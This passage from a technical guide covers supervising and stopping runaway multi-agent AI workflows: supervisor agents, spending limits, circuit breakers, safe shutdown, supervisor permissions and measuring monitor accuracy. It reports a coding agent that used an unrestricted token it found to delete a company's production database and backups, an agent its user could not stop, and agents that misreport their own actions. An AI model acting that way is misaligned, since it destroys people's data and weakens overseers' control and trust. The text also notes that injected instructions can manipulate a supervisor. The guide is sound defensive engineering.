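| 3 (26 tasks) | 691,330 | 489,220 | −29.23% | 5 (19.23%) | 7 (26.92%) |
| All (165 tasks) | 527,760 | 371,120 | −29.68% | 84 (50.91%) | 84 (50.91%) |

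Accuracy changed by two tasks on each of Levels 2 and 3, which could easily be chance. The token saving is larger, but it varies with the number of attempts per question. Lin and colleagues report savings of 29.68% for one attempt, 16.62% for two and 26.45% for three, so the headline figure is the highest of the three. If the token counts are running averages over the attempts, the second attempt saved nothing, using about 407,000 tokens per task without the supervisor and 408,000 with it.

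On the ten most expensive tasks from each level, the saving rose to 50.13%. Selection may explain part of that saving. Costs vary between runs of the same task, so if Lin and colleagues chose the tasks by their cost in the unsupervised runs, some would have been cheaper in a second run even without a supervisor.

The supervisor also reduced the variance of token use on Level 2 by 63%, which means the standard deviation fell by about 39%. The average fell by 35%, so the spread relative to the average hardly changed. An alarm threshold set as a multiple of the average could keep about the same multiple.

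Lin and colleagues ran the other five benchmarks with a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, and savings were smaller on most of them. They ranged from 5.60% on reading comprehension to 23.74% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Accuracy fell slightly on two of the five.

### Where the saving comes from

An ablation test removes one part of a system at a time. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* gives these results for all 165 GAIA tasks.

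| Version | Correct answers | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 84 (50.91%) | 527,759 |
| Full supervisor | 84 (50.91%) | 371,119 |
| Without error correction | 79 (47.88%) | 354,226 |
| Without guidance | 80 (48.48%) | 363,644 |
| Without compression of observations | 82 (49.70%) | 443,520 |

Compression accounts for almost half of the saving. Removing guidance, the part that deals with loops and detours, lowered average token use by about 2%. Lin and colleagues argue that guidance and error correction protect accuracy, but the differences are only four or five tasks out of 165. The result is therefore mainly evidence that shorter observations make agents cheaper. We can learn little from it about how well a supervisor catches runaway agents, which may be too rare in GAIA to affect the average.

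### What the supervisor itself costs

The paper reports that the supervisor accounts for 15.45% of tokens. The published token counts show that this is a share of the supervised total, not of the unsupervised total as the appendix says. Under supervision, the agents used 314,070 tokens per task and the supervisor used 57,050, which is 15.4% of the combined 371,120 and 10.8% of the 527,760 used without supervision.

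Using fewer tokens doesn't always lower the bill. The agents used 213,690 fewer tokens per task, worth $0.43 at the earlier price of $2 per million, while the supervisor's tokens cost at least $0.11. But many of the saved tokens would have been repeated text, which is cheaper when cached. If cached text is billed at one tenth of the normal price and the supervisor's own input gets no discount, the supervisor costs more than it saves when repeated text exceeds about 81% of the saved tokens. In the earlier 20-turn example, repeated text made up 91% of the input. Builders should therefore measure the saving in money, with caching switched on.

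The supervisor also increased the average task time by 37%, from 234 seconds to 321. Without compression, the average was 236 seconds, so nearly all of the delay came from rewriting long observations.

### AWorld's Guard agent

The Guard agent in AWorld, another open-source framework, checks and corrects a working agent's reasoning on demand. In *Profile-Aware Maneuvering*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the working agent on a benchmark to find its typical mistakes, then gave the Guard a profile of them. They report that the working agent did better on GAIA with the profiled Guard than with an ordinary Guard or none. A team could build a similar profile from its own records of failed runs.

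The Guard mainly checks facts and reasoning, while SupervisorAgent also looks for wasted effort. Lin and colleagues compared the two in AWorld on 30 expensive GAIA tasks.

| Version of AWorld | Correct answers | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| No supervision | 7 (23.33%) | 155,239 |
| Guard agent | 9 (30.00%) | 353,738 |
| SupervisorAgent | 11 (36.67%) | 224,480 |

SupervisorAgent used 36.54% fewer tokens than the Guard but 45% more than the framework used with no supervision. The extra tokens may have improved accuracy in this framework, but SupervisorAgent completed only two more tasks than the Guard.

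This version of SupervisorAgent also lacked the four-rule filter. Lin and colleagues gave SupervisorAgent to the AWorld agent as a tool and instructed the agent to call it while gathering information and reviewing its reasoning. This protects less well against a runaway agent than a filter that runs outside the agent, because an agent caught in a loop may never call the tool.

### Failures that Lin and colleagues report

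When a supervisor compresses an observation, it can leave out important details or invent them. This was a risk in OAgents, a third framework tested, where some observations exceeded 200,000 characters. Compression can also remove page structure and signs that a text has been cut off, which may look like clutter but help an agent decide what to do next. Keeping the original text in the trace would at least let someone check what the agent never saw.

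Guidance can also fail to end a loop. SupervisorAgent gives guidance at most twice per sub-task to avoid endless corrections, so something else has to stop an agent that keeps looping after that.

How often the rules fire depends on the model behind the agents. Qwen3-235B made more basic mistakes than GPT-4.1, such as badly formatted tool calls, so it triggered error correction much more often, which reduced the net saving. A stronger model's mistakes may be too subtle for the rules to catch. The settings also depend on the framework. For OAgents, Lin and colleagues raised the length limit from 3,000 to 10,000 characters because its normal outputs are longer.

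All of these tests used models from 2025 and measured accuracy, tokens and time on benchmarks. They didn't measure how many real incidents the supervisor would detect, how quickly it would detect them, or how often it would interrupt healthy work.

### Newer supervisors

*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) added a monitor to SWE-agent, a coding agent. When the agent departs from its plan or switches back and forth between activities, the monitor replaces the step in the agent's history with a message about the problem. When the agent stalls, it keeps the step and adds advice. On tasks with reproducible problems, the monitor cut the back-and-forth behaviour by more than 90% for every model and shortened the runs. Removing a step from the history doesn't undo its effects elsewhere, so this method suits code edits better than payments.

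*AgentTether* (2026) checks at two points: after a tool returns but before the agent sees the result, and after the agent writes a reply but before the system accepts it. At the first point, it uses a moving average of recent scores so that one odd step doesn't trigger an intervention:

new average = a × latest score + (1 − a) × old average.

Suppose a is 0.3, the alarm limit is 0.6, and normal steps score 0. One step with the maximum score of 1 raises the average to only 0.3. Two in a row raise it to 0.51 and three to 0.66, which sets off the alarm. This averaging delays the alarm by two steps, which is too long for something like deleting a database. AgentTether therefore treats an unexpected destructive action as direct evidence and warns the agent. In other cases, it uses the least disruptive response available.

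*AgentStop* (2026) goes further and ends runs that seem likely to fail. It is meant for agents that run on people's own computers, where the main cost is energy. On coding tasks, it could reduce wasted energy by up to 18–19% while losing less than 5% of the useful results. Its predictions in the first ten steps were only moderately accurate, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. According to the paper, it is unclear whether the learned rule would work with other kinds of agents.

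Canale and Soulis ran the most informative test of current models. Their agents handled refunds, recalls and stock records in a simulated online shop. Before each irreversible action, a supervisor saw the run so far and could either let the action proceed or replace it. It could intervene only once per run and didn't know whether the run would fail. Of the 87 test runs, 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success.

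To score an intervention, the researchers restored the shop to its state before the action, made the replacement, and let the agent continue five times. They did the same with the original action. If the agent succeeded four times out of five with the replacement and once without it, the supervisor gained 60 points (80% − 20%). This avoids crediting the supervisor for runs where the agent would have recovered by itself.

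| Supervisor | Average gain on failing runs | Interventions on 25 healthy runs | Judgements per run | Output tokens per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.5 points | 2 | 10.0 | 5,906 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.5 | 3 | 9.1 | 8,660 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.5 | 1 | 11.1 | 1,732 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32.9 | 8 | 9.3 | 1,766 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.6 | 3 | 8.6 | 1,008 |

The two best supervisors also wrote the most before each verdict, so limiting how much a supervisor writes to save money may make its judgements worse. With only five models, the pattern could have other causes.

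A model that explains failures well afterwards may not be good at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points higher on the same 62 runs when it saw the whole failed run and knew that it had failed. As a live supervisor, it tended to step in early and make the agent read another document, which didn't stop the agent from making the same mistake later.

Needless interventions did almost no harm in the simulated shop, because the agents still finished their tasks. But failures made up 71% of the test runs, and they would be much rarer in a real service. If 5% of 10,000 runs were failing and the supervisor matched Gemini's rates, it would intervene in about 475 failing runs and 760 healthy ones.

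The test also provides little evidence about runaway costs. Canale and Soulis studied single agents and left out runs that reached their step limit, because correcting one action can't fix inefficiency. This would exclude most endless loops.

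## Stopping a runaway workflow

How much money a runaway workflow wastes depends on how fast it spends and how long it keeps running after the fault begins. That time is the sum of the detection delay and the response time, which runs from the alert until the spending ends:

loss ≈ spending rate × (detection delay + response time).

The accounting agent in Mandiant's report spent at least $833 a minute, at no more than about $3.33 a call.

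| What stops the run | Time after the fault begins | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| A limit of 200 calls | Under 48 seconds | $670 |
| An automatic stop based on spending | 2 minutes | $1,700 |
| A person who reads an alert | 15 minutes | $12,500 |

The 200-call limit works best because nobody has to notice a fault before it takes effect. It caps the loss at the price of 200 calls, whether the agent makes them in a minute or a week.

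An automatic stop based on spending is slower because it has to connect two kinds of control. According to KodeKloud, a training company, the AWS controls that track spending can't stop anything. It proposes a circuit breaker that links them to the controls that can stop a workflow but don't measure its cost in dollars. The circuit breaker reacts within a minute or two.

Fast detection achieves little if the response is slow. Cohesity, a company that sells data recovery, points out that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, was monitoring its systems during an intrusion by an AI agent in 2026. The response still took four and a half days to catch up, by which time the agent had carried out about 17,600 actions.

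The equation assumes a steady spending rate, but fan-out can make the rate increase. If a workflow starts at $1 a minute and doubles its rate every minute, it spends $31 in five minutes and $1,023 in ten.

### Six responses, from mildest to most severe

| Response | Who or what may trigger it | Cost of a wrong trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Notify someone | Any rule, or the supervisor | A few minutes of attention; after too many, people ignore the alerts |
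| Slow the run down | Ordinary code, or the supervisor | Late results, and timeouts that may cause retries |
| Switch off a tool | A circuit breaker; the supervisor, for one run | Agents lose a working tool and may give worse answers |
| Pause for approval | A rule about certain actions, or the supervisor | The run waits for a person, perhaps overnight |
| Stop the run | A hard limit, a person, or the supervisor on strong evidence | Lost work and half-finished actions |
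| Revoke credentials | A person on call; code only for a short list of clear signs | Every workflow that uses the credential stops |

The right response depends on how likely the fault is and how much is at stake. Let p be the probability that the run is faulty, L the loss that a response prevents if it is, and C the cost of responding to a healthy run. Responding is worthwhile when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means

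p > C ÷ (C + L).

Suppose a person needs ten minutes to investigate a suspicious run that spends $5 a minute. An immediate response would save $50. The other costs below are also invented, except in the last row, which uses roughly the spending rate of the thief who supplied Jet Night.

| Response | Cost if wrong | Loss prevented if right | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the run | $5 | $50 | 9% |
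| Stop the run and discard its work | $40 | $50 | 44% |
| Revoke a key that 20 workflows share | $1,000 | $50 | 95% |
| Revoke the same key during a theft at $2,000 a minute | $1,000 | $20,000 | 5% |

Revoking a key makes sense when theft is suspected, but not when a run is only mildly suspicious. The decision is easier if each workflow has its own key, because a mistaken revocation then stops only one workflow.

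The main problem with notifications is getting them to someone who can act. AWS recommends sending alerts about agent faults to the team that develops the agent, along with the pattern that triggered the alert, and alerts about infrastructure faults to the operations team. It also recommends a written procedure for each type of anomaly. Five minutes spent working out what an alert means would cost about $4,200 at the accounting agent's rate.

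A pause is most useful before an irreversible action. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reports that a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, deleted the company's production database and all its backups in nine seconds. The agent had hit a credential mismatch, found an access token elsewhere in the system and used it for the deletion. According to the founder, Jer Crane, the deletion required no confirmation and the token had no restrictions. He concluded that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing". An approval rule therefore has to be part of the code that carries out the deletion, and the agent must have no other credential that permits it.

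Stopping an agent doesn't stop a thief who has its key, so revoking the key is a separate step. Even that may not be enough. Help Net Security reports that some intruders created backdoor accounts to keep their access, so someone also has to look for accounts and keys that appeared after the break-in.

### Hard limits

Code has to check a hard limit before each call so that it can still refuse the call. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends limits per cycle (one pass through the agent's loop), per task and per day. It recommends enforcing them at the gateway, outside the agent's loop, so that an instruction hidden in a web page can't make the agent ignore them. Forcepoint also advises separate budgets for API keys, users and teams, according to TechRadar.

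Here is a possible set of limits for the competitor report, which normally costs $0.21, if a team runs it 1,000 times a day.

| Limit | Amount | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | $0.20 | One call with an enormous context | A loop of cheap calls |
| Run | $2 | A loop or fan-out in one run | A thousand runs that cost $1 each |
| Day | $400 | A bad update that makes every run expensive | Another workflow that has no limit |
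| Team, per day | $1,000 | Heavy spending across all the team's workflows | Calls that bypass the gateway |

The exact cost of a model call isn't known in advance, but the code can limit the length of the reply and reserve the highest possible cost. At the earlier prices, a call with 10,000 input tokens and at most 2,000 output tokens could cost up to $0.04. If the reply has only 500 tokens, the call costs $0.025 and the code returns $0.015 to the budget. For a rented machine, the code can reserve the hourly price multiplied by the longest time the machine may run.

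Reservations are essential when agents run in parallel. Suppose ten agents check the budget at the same moment, all find $0.04 left, and each starts a $0.04 call. Together, the calls cost $0.40. To prevent this, the code must check the balance and deduct the reservation in a single operation that no other request can interrupt.

Some limits don't stop spending. *Token Amplification* (2026), a post on tianpan.co, argues that a cap has to abort the request, because one that only logs a warning lets the run continue. An executive named Jenkins told Fortune (2026) that his token wallet charged his card another $1,000 every time it ran out. He didn't worry about the charges until he saw the total.

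A provider can also raise a limit without being asked. Multiplayer.it's *Google Cloud* relays the account of Jesse Davies, the founder of Agentic Labs, who owed Google about US$18,400 after one night. Davies says an attacker found an old public service of his that held an API key and sent it more than 60,000 requests. His budget of 10 Australian dollars ran out within minutes, but the charges continued. When they passed $1,000, he says, Google moved his account to a higher tier and raised its ceiling from $2,000 to somewhere between $20,000 and $100,000 without notifying him. Google seemed willing to waive the debt, but a builder should still check whether a provider's ceiling can rise automatically before relying on it.

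### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

When each agent has its own spending limit, the maximum cost of a run grows with the number of agents. If the limit is $2 and an orchestrator starts five sub-agents that each start five more, the run has 31 agents and can cost up to $62.

The simplest solution is to take each sub-agent's budget out of its parent's. The orchestrator of the competitor report might keep $0.50 of the $2 for its own calls, give the search and extraction agents $0.60 each, and hold $0.30 in reserve. If the search agent starts three helpers, it has to pay for them from its $0.60, perhaps by giving them $0.15 each and keeping $0.15. The budgets can't add up to more than $2, however many levels of agents the run creates.

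With fixed shares, the search agent might run out of money with one page left to read while the extraction agent has $0.40 it doesn't need. Returning unspent money to the parent helps, and so does keeping a reserve that the orchestrator can use to top up an agent that shows progress. A single shared pool would avoid the problem, but one looping agent could then empty it and stop all the others.

Limits on the number of agents are easier to set up but weaker. OpenParallax, an open-source agent program, allows ten sub-agents at once by default and ends each after 15 minutes. These settings protect the computer's memory and processor but don't cap the total number of sub-agents, because a new one can start whenever another finishes. OpenParallax could still run 40 full-length sub-agents an hour, or more if some finish early.

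### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker can act on any condition that code can check, such as a series of failures, while a hard limit acts on a total. Engineers often put a circuit breaker in front of a tool. After, say, five failures in a row, the breaker opens, and further calls return an error immediately. A minute later it lets one test call through. If that call succeeds, normal service resumes. Otherwise, the breaker waits another minute.

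LangSight's *Circuit Breakers for AI Agents* (2026), a vendor's article, gives the example of a database tool that goes down at 3 a.m. while three agents depend on it. Each call takes 30 seconds to time out. With the layers of retries described earlier, one task could send 27 requests and spend 13.5 minutes waiting. A breaker that opens after five failures cuts the wait to 2.5 minutes. If all three agents share the breaker, the other two don't have to wait for their own calls to time out to detect the failure.

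This kind of breaker blocks calls to the tool but not to the model. Each time an agent asks for a blocked tool, it still makes a model call that costs money, so the error message should include an alternative or an instruction to end the task. Another breaker has to monitor the whole run. According to SC Media, Forcepoint recommends breakers that stop a run when it exceeds a limit on steps, recursion depth (how many levels of follow-up tasks it has created) or cost.

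With controls like these, the research agent in Forcepoint's simulation stopped after one tool call and $0.02, compared with 500 calls and $10 without them. The $10 is the price per call multiplied by the 500-call cap. Forcepoint set both for the demonstration, so the figure isn't an estimate of real losses. The "unlimited" run also ended at a hard limit, the 500-call cap.

A breaker could allow for legitimate research by letting the agent follow the first ten topics that a source suggests, then pausing for approval of the rest. In Forcepoint's example, that would raise the cost from $0.02 to $0.22.

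### Fixed limits or judgement

Builders disagree about how much of this work fixed limits can do. Those who rely on them argue that ordinary code gives the same answer every time, costs almost nothing to run and can't be manipulated by a persuasive message. AWS counts stopping conditions that don't depend on "agent self-restraint" as a sign of a mature system. Tobias Schmidt, the consultant who publicised the Bedrock theft, argues that existing controls would have prevented both that incident and the DN42 bill. One of his suggestions in InfoQ is an AWS policy that blocks expensive types of machine. Restricting an agent to small machines reduces the damage it can do without requiring anyone to judge whether its plan makes sense.

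One argument against fixed cost limits is that normal costs vary widely. Of the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, one in a hundred cost $178 or more. A limit of $178 would cut off those long sessions, some of which may have been the most valuable, but would let an ordinary session waste nearly 300 times its usual cost. A lower limit would prevent more waste but also end more useful work. AWS itself warns that restricting agents too heavily can make them complete fewer tasks. A fixed limit also wouldn't stop an orchestrator that assigns every job twice if the doubled cost stays below the limit.

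Some vendors now sell breakers that use judgement. *Capsule Security Launches 'AI Circuit Breaker' to Stop Rogue Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports the company's claim at launch that its breaker uses specialised models to catch harmful actions before they run, without the delay of review by a large model. The tests by Canale and Soulis give some reason for caution about live judgement in general, since one of the five models they tried intervened in 8 of 25 healthy runs.

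Fixed limits have the stronger case for preventing the largest losses, because they work even when nothing recognises the fault. Judgement is more useful below the ceiling, where it can separate a long run from a stuck one. The two fit together if the limits decide when to ask for a judgement. For the competitor report, that could work as follows:

- At $0.60, about three times the normal cost, the supervisor reads the trace. It can let the run continue to $1.20, or it can pause or stop it.
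- At $1.20, the run pauses until a person approves more spending.
- At $2, the code stops the run, whatever the supervisor or the approver decided earlier.

The builder can also respond to a limit without stopping the workflow. AWS suggests summarising the history when the context grows too large, and slowing calls as a daily budget runs low. It recommends slowing calls for sustained heavy use and stopping individual runaway sessions, so that a busy day doesn't shut the service down.

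The practitioner post *AI Agent Cost Explosions and How We Fixed Them with Quota Governance* (tianpan.co) describes a system that responds in stages as usage approaches a limit. It logs a minor entry at 60% of the limit and a warning at 80%. At 95%, it adds growing delays between calls and messages the team, and at 100% it stops the run and pages the team. The post identifies the 95% step as the most important because it gives people time to act.

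The time gained depends on the delays. With a $1,000 limit, the accounting agent would have gone from 80% to 100% of the limit in about 14 seconds, and from 95% to 100% in under four. If the code instead allowed only one call a minute from 95% onwards, the remaining $50 would pay for 15 calls and last 15 minutes. The delay has to apply to the whole run, because 100 parallel agents each making one call a minute would spend the $50 within the first minute.

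### Stopping safely

A stop button doesn't work if it only sends the agent a message, because the agent may be busy or ignore it. Security Boulevard's *Meta's AI Safety Chief Couldn't Stop Her Own Agent* (2026) describes a user, Yue, who couldn't use her phone to stop her agent, and calls for a remote switch that overrides whatever the agent is doing. In a multi-agent workflow, that switch has to stop the whole run. If it stops only one agent, the orchestrator may register the task as failed and assign it to a new agent.

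An immediate stop can also leave work half done. An agent might have sent a customer a refund but not yet recorded it, in which case a resumed run could send the refund again. A sensible order is:

1. The gateway refuses all new model and tool calls from the run.
2. Ordinary code finishes or reverses the action in progress.
3. The code saves the history, the files and a list of every change made outside the workflow.
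4. It ends the agents' processes and cancels queued jobs and retries.
5. It shuts down the run's machines and checks with the provider that they have stopped.

Where possible, related changes should go into one database transaction, which makes either all of them or none. This doesn't work across separate companies' systems. For payments, the code can attach a unique identifier to each request so that the payment service can recognise and reject duplicates. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be reversed, so a person has to deal with the result.

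Saving a run's state makes a mistaken stop much cheaper because someone can resume the run. In the earlier example, a wrong stop might then cost $5 instead of $40, and stopping would be worthwhile at a 9% chance of a fault instead of 44%. The run should resume from a point before the fault began, because a history full of failed attempts is expensive to resend and may lead the agent to repeat them. It should also keep its old spending total so that a loop doesn't get a full new budget each time it restarts.

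Cloud machines can keep running after the workflow stops, so they need to be shut down separately. Giving each machine an expiry time when it starts protects against a failed shutdown. Deleting a machine and its disk immediately is risky because the disk may hold the only copy of the results. An AWS tool for removing unused disks takes a snapshot, or saved copy, before deleting a disk, and a shutdown routine can do the same.

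After a stop, someone has to find out what the agents changed. Cohesity warns that an agent can misreport its own actions, either by mistake or because an attacker has compromised it, so its account isn't evidence by itself. The gateway's records and the provider's activity log are better places to start.

### When the supervisor fails

If a supervisor crashes, the workflow can either continue unwatched or stop until the supervisor returns. With the second option, a monitoring fault can shut down every workflow in the company, which might cost more than the occasional runaway.

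Short-lived spending permits are a compromise. The supervisor allows each run to spend a small amount, such as $0.50, over the next five minutes, and renews the permit while the run looks healthy. If the supervisor stops responding, the permits expire and the agents pause, so 50 runs in progress can spend at most $25 before they stop. The gateway should refuse irreversible actions as soon as it detects the outage, and alert a person.

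The gateway also has to detect a supervisor that is running but stuck. A stuck supervisor can still send an "alive" signal every ten seconds while its queue of unread steps grows. A better signal includes the time of the last step the supervisor checked, so that the gateway can identify when the supervisor has fallen behind.

A runaway workflow can disable its supervisor. If both use the same provider account, thousands of calls from the agents may exhaust the account's rate limit, and the provider will then reject the supervisor's calls too. The supervisor therefore needs its own key and its own share of the rate limit. It also needs a hard spending limit, because it too calls a model repeatedly. The hard limits on the agents should keep working without the supervisor.

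### What the supervisor should be allowed to do

The supervisor reads text that agents have collected from web pages, emails and files, and some of that text may contain instructions meant to manipulate the supervisor. So it is safest to let the supervisor restrict a run but never give the run more freedom than a person has approved.

| Should be able to | Should not be able to |
|---|---|
| Read traces, token counts and costs | Edit or delete those records |
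| Lower a run's budget or slow it down | Raise a hard limit |
| Switch off a tool for one run | Use the agents' tools, or give an agent a new one |
| Pause or stop the runs it watches | Approve an action that needs a person's approval |
| Ask for a credential's revocation | Read, create or revoke credentials |
| Ask the shutdown code to stop a run's machines | Delete machines, disks or backups |
| Report a problem with its own rules | Change its own rules or permissions |

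With these permissions, someone who deceives the supervisor can make it miss a fault or stop healthy work, but can't use it to spend money or steal data. Needless stops could still do a lot of harm, so the code should limit how many runs the supervisor can stop without human approval, for example to five an hour. This cap doesn't apply to runs stopped by hard limits.

The cloud provider's access rules should enforce the list, because the supervisor could ignore instructions in its prompt. AWS, for example, lets customers restrict its cost-management agent this way. Administrators should review accounts labelled as cost monitors as strictly as any others. In one of the thefts that Google and Mandiant investigated, the intruder disguised a backdoor account as an internal tool for optimising bills.

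## Measuring how well the monitoring works

A team should check how often a supervisor is right before letting it pause or stop runs. Six measures cover most of what matters.

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (also called recall) | Share of faulty runs that trigger an alert | It leaves out faults nobody ever noticed |
| False-alarm rate | Share of normal runs that trigger an alert | A tiny share of many runs is still a lot of alerts |
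| Precision | Share of alerts that point to a real fault | It changes when faults become rarer, even if the supervisor stays the same |
| Detection delay | Time from the start of a fault to the alert | It leaves out faults that never trigger an alert |
| Money lost | Spending from the start of a fault until the run stops | One huge incident can dominate the average |
| The monitor's own cost | Model calls, storage and staff time | Teams tend to forget the staff time |

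Detection delay is the easiest measure to misread because it covers only the faulty runs that the supervisor catches. The money lost has to include the runs it misses too. Suppose ten runs a day go wrong, and each wastes $5 a minute until the supervisor or a $500 hard limit stops it. One supervisor catches nine of them after ten minutes each, and another catches six after two minutes each. The second has a much shorter average delay, but it loses $2,060 a day (6 × $10 + 4 × $500), compared with $950 for the first (9 × $50 + 1 × $500).

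### Why most alerts are false when faults are rare

If f is the share of runs that are faulty, r the catch rate and a the false-alarm rate, then

precision = f × r ÷ (f × r + (1 − f) × a).

When f is small, normal runs so outnumber faulty ones that even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alerts than real ones. Suppose 10 of a workflow's 10,000 daily runs are faulty. The table compares two thresholds, using assumed catch rates and the false-alarm rates from the earlier example of skewed costs.

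| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs caught (assumed) | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Normal runs flagged | 1.8%, or about 180 | 0.135%, or about 13 or 14 |
| Alerts per day | About 190 | About 20 |
| Precision | Under 5% | About 31% |
| Investigation time, at ten minutes per alert | 31 hours | 3 hours |

The loose threshold catches three more faults a day but takes about 28 more hours of work, or more than nine hours per extra fault. If staff time costs $60 an hour, each extra fault costs about $560 to find, so the loose threshold pays off only when a missed fault wastes more than that.

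It also assumes that someone investigates all 190 alerts. If the staff investigate fewer than two-thirds of them, they will find fewer than six faults a day, which is worse than using the strict threshold and reading every alert.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides some evidence of how quickly attention fades. It describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used a coding agent that asked for permission before running commands. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, with a refusal rate of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an on-call engineer, but a person who sees 190 alerts a day is in a similar position.

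Naagarajan and Streif measured their detector's precision with a threshold that flagged 10% of successful runs. Precision was 25% if 5% of runs fail and 6% if 1% do. Both figures imply that the detector caught about 63% of failures. At the fault rate in the example, one run in 1,000, its precision would be about 0.6%. They recommend using such a detector to rank runs for human review. A team that can investigate 20 runs a day can then look at the 20 most suspicious, whatever their scores.

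### Replaying old traces

A test of a supervisor needs a definition of a fault that is narrower than "any error". *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* found at least one error in 1,890 of 2,790 research runs (67.7%), and a supervisor that reported all of those would be useless.

*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) kept only 1,000 of the faulty runs for its test set, after filtering out those with problems such as missing records or errors with no verifiable source. For a cost supervisor, a workable rule is to label a run faulty if someone who had read the whole trace would have stopped it early.

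The team then feeds old traces to the supervisor one step at a time, so that it sees only what it would have seen during the run. The team should set thresholds using older traces and test them on newer ones, because a threshold tends to look more accurate than it is on the runs used to choose it.

Finding the missed faults is harder than checking the alerts. With the strict threshold above, about 9,980 runs a day are unflagged, and 4 of them are faulty. A reviewer who read 200 of the unflagged runs at random each day would find one missed fault about every 12 days. Reading the unflagged runs with the highest costs or suspicion scores should find more, as should following up customer complaints and unexplained charges.

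Replaying recorded runs tests only detection, because a recorded agent can't react to a hint or a spending limit. Testing those interventions requires a live copy of the workflow, like the simulated shop that Canale and Soulis restored before each attempt.

### Injecting faults

If real faults are rare, the team has to inject some. It should pair each one with a normal case that looks similar, because a supervisor that flags everything would also catch every injected fault.

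| Injected fault | How to create it | Matched normal case |
|---|---|---|
| Failing tool | The gateway returns a timeout for every call to one tool | The tool fails twice and then recovers |
| Source that always suggests more work | A test page adds five new topics to every answer | A page lists 30 real topics and then stops |
| Slow cost rise | Software raises the recorded cost per task by 7.5% from a chosen day | Twice as many requests arrive at the usual cost |
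| Missing records | One agent stops reporting its token counts | The agent has no work that day |

These tests should run in a separate account with a low hard limit, because the supervisor may fail them.

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) show why the matched cases matter in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*. They tested their own system, Sauron, which checks finished work against a list of requirements. Sauron looks for evidence in the trace and in the files and data the agent left behind, and a separate step compares each claim with its source. The test used 637 pairs of runs, with one faulty and one clean version in each pair.

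| Checker | Faulty runs caught | Clean runs flagged | Cost per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% | $0.21 |
| Autorubric, with the full trace | 84% | 13% | $0.26 |
| Gandalf, with the full trace | 74% | 7% | $0.99 |
| Autorubric, with only the agent's reply | 51% | 68% | $0.02 |

The last checker was more likely to flag a clean run than a faulty one. Without the clean runs, it would seem to catch half of all faults.

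Sauron's figures are very good, but they would still give a precision of under 5% on the workflow with 10 faulty runs in 10,000. Using Sauron to check every run would cost $2,100 a day. Checking only the 190 or so runs that the loose threshold flags would cost about $40 and, if Sauron's error rates held, leave about nine real alerts and four false ones. That is probably optimistic, since normal runs that look odd enough to flag are harder to clear than average ones. Sauron also needs the finished work, so it can't stop a run in progress.

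Another way to get reliable labels is to insert a single error into a successful run. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a benchmark of 12,326 failed runs made this way. It includes only runs that failed because of the inserted error, so the cause of each failure is known.

Small tests provide little evidence about low error rates. If a supervisor catches all of 20 injected faults, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. If it raises no false alarms in 300 normal runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be 1%, or 100 false alarms a day at 10,000 normal runs a day. Confirming a false-alarm rate below 0.135% takes about 2,200 normal runs with no alarms.

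### Giving the supervisor power in stages

After the tests with injected faults, the supervisor can watch live work without the power to act, while hard limits stay on throughout. It records what it would have done and when, and people check those decisions afterwards. This shows how many healthy runs it would have interrupted and roughly how much money it would have saved.

The team can then add powers one at a time, starting with a single workflow:

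1. Notify someone, who records whether each alert was real.
2. Slow a run down.
3. Switch off a tool for one run.
4. Pause a run for approval.
5. Stop a run.
6. Ask for a credential's revocation.

The measured precision helps decide whether an alert should pause a run, stop it or do neither. In the earlier example, pausing a run was worthwhile above a 9% chance of a fault, and stopping it and discarding its work was worthwhile above 44%. The loose threshold's precision, under 5%, is too low for either. The strict threshold's precision, about 31%, is high enough for a pause but not for a stop, unless the code saves the run's state so that a wrong stop loses little work.

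When the supervisor is first allowed to intervene in a new way, it could do so on a random half of the runs it flags and only notify someone about the rest. Comparing the two halves shows whether the intervention saved money or the runs would have recovered anyway. The team should also check that stopped runs have ended, by looking for later calls at the gateway and machines still switched on.

### What to test again after a change

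| Change | Likely effect | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' model | Different token use, step counts and mistakes | Baselines, thresholds and all injected faults |
| The supervisor's model or prompt | Different verdicts on the same evidence | All stored traces and injected faults |
| The agents' instructions or tools | New normal sequences of steps | False-alarm rate, and the graph of permitted links |
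| Prices | The same behaviour at a different cost | Stored costs at the new prices, then every limit in dollars |

A price cut can weaken a spending limit without anyone noticing. If the price of tokens halves, a $2 limit allows twice as many calls, so a loop runs twice as long before the limit stops it.

A detector can also perform worse when something outside the agents changes. Naagarajan and Streif tested a text-based detector on the same agent with different models playing the customers. It scored 0.805 when GPT-4o played them and 0.547 when another model did, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. A detector's score could drop similarly in a customer-service workflow if customers started using AI assistants to write their messages.

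Fixing a monitor can also make it miss things it used to catch. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested Anthropic's monitor for coding agents by inserting harmful actions into real coding traces. After Anthropic improved the monitor, Apollo tested it again on examples Anthropic had never seen. The monitor caught about half of the actions it had previously missed, but it missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. A team that retests only the old failures would not find the new ones.

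### How well models find faults in traces

An alert is more useful if it names the agent at fault and the step where the trouble began. Two benchmarks from May 2025 tested whether language models could identify both.

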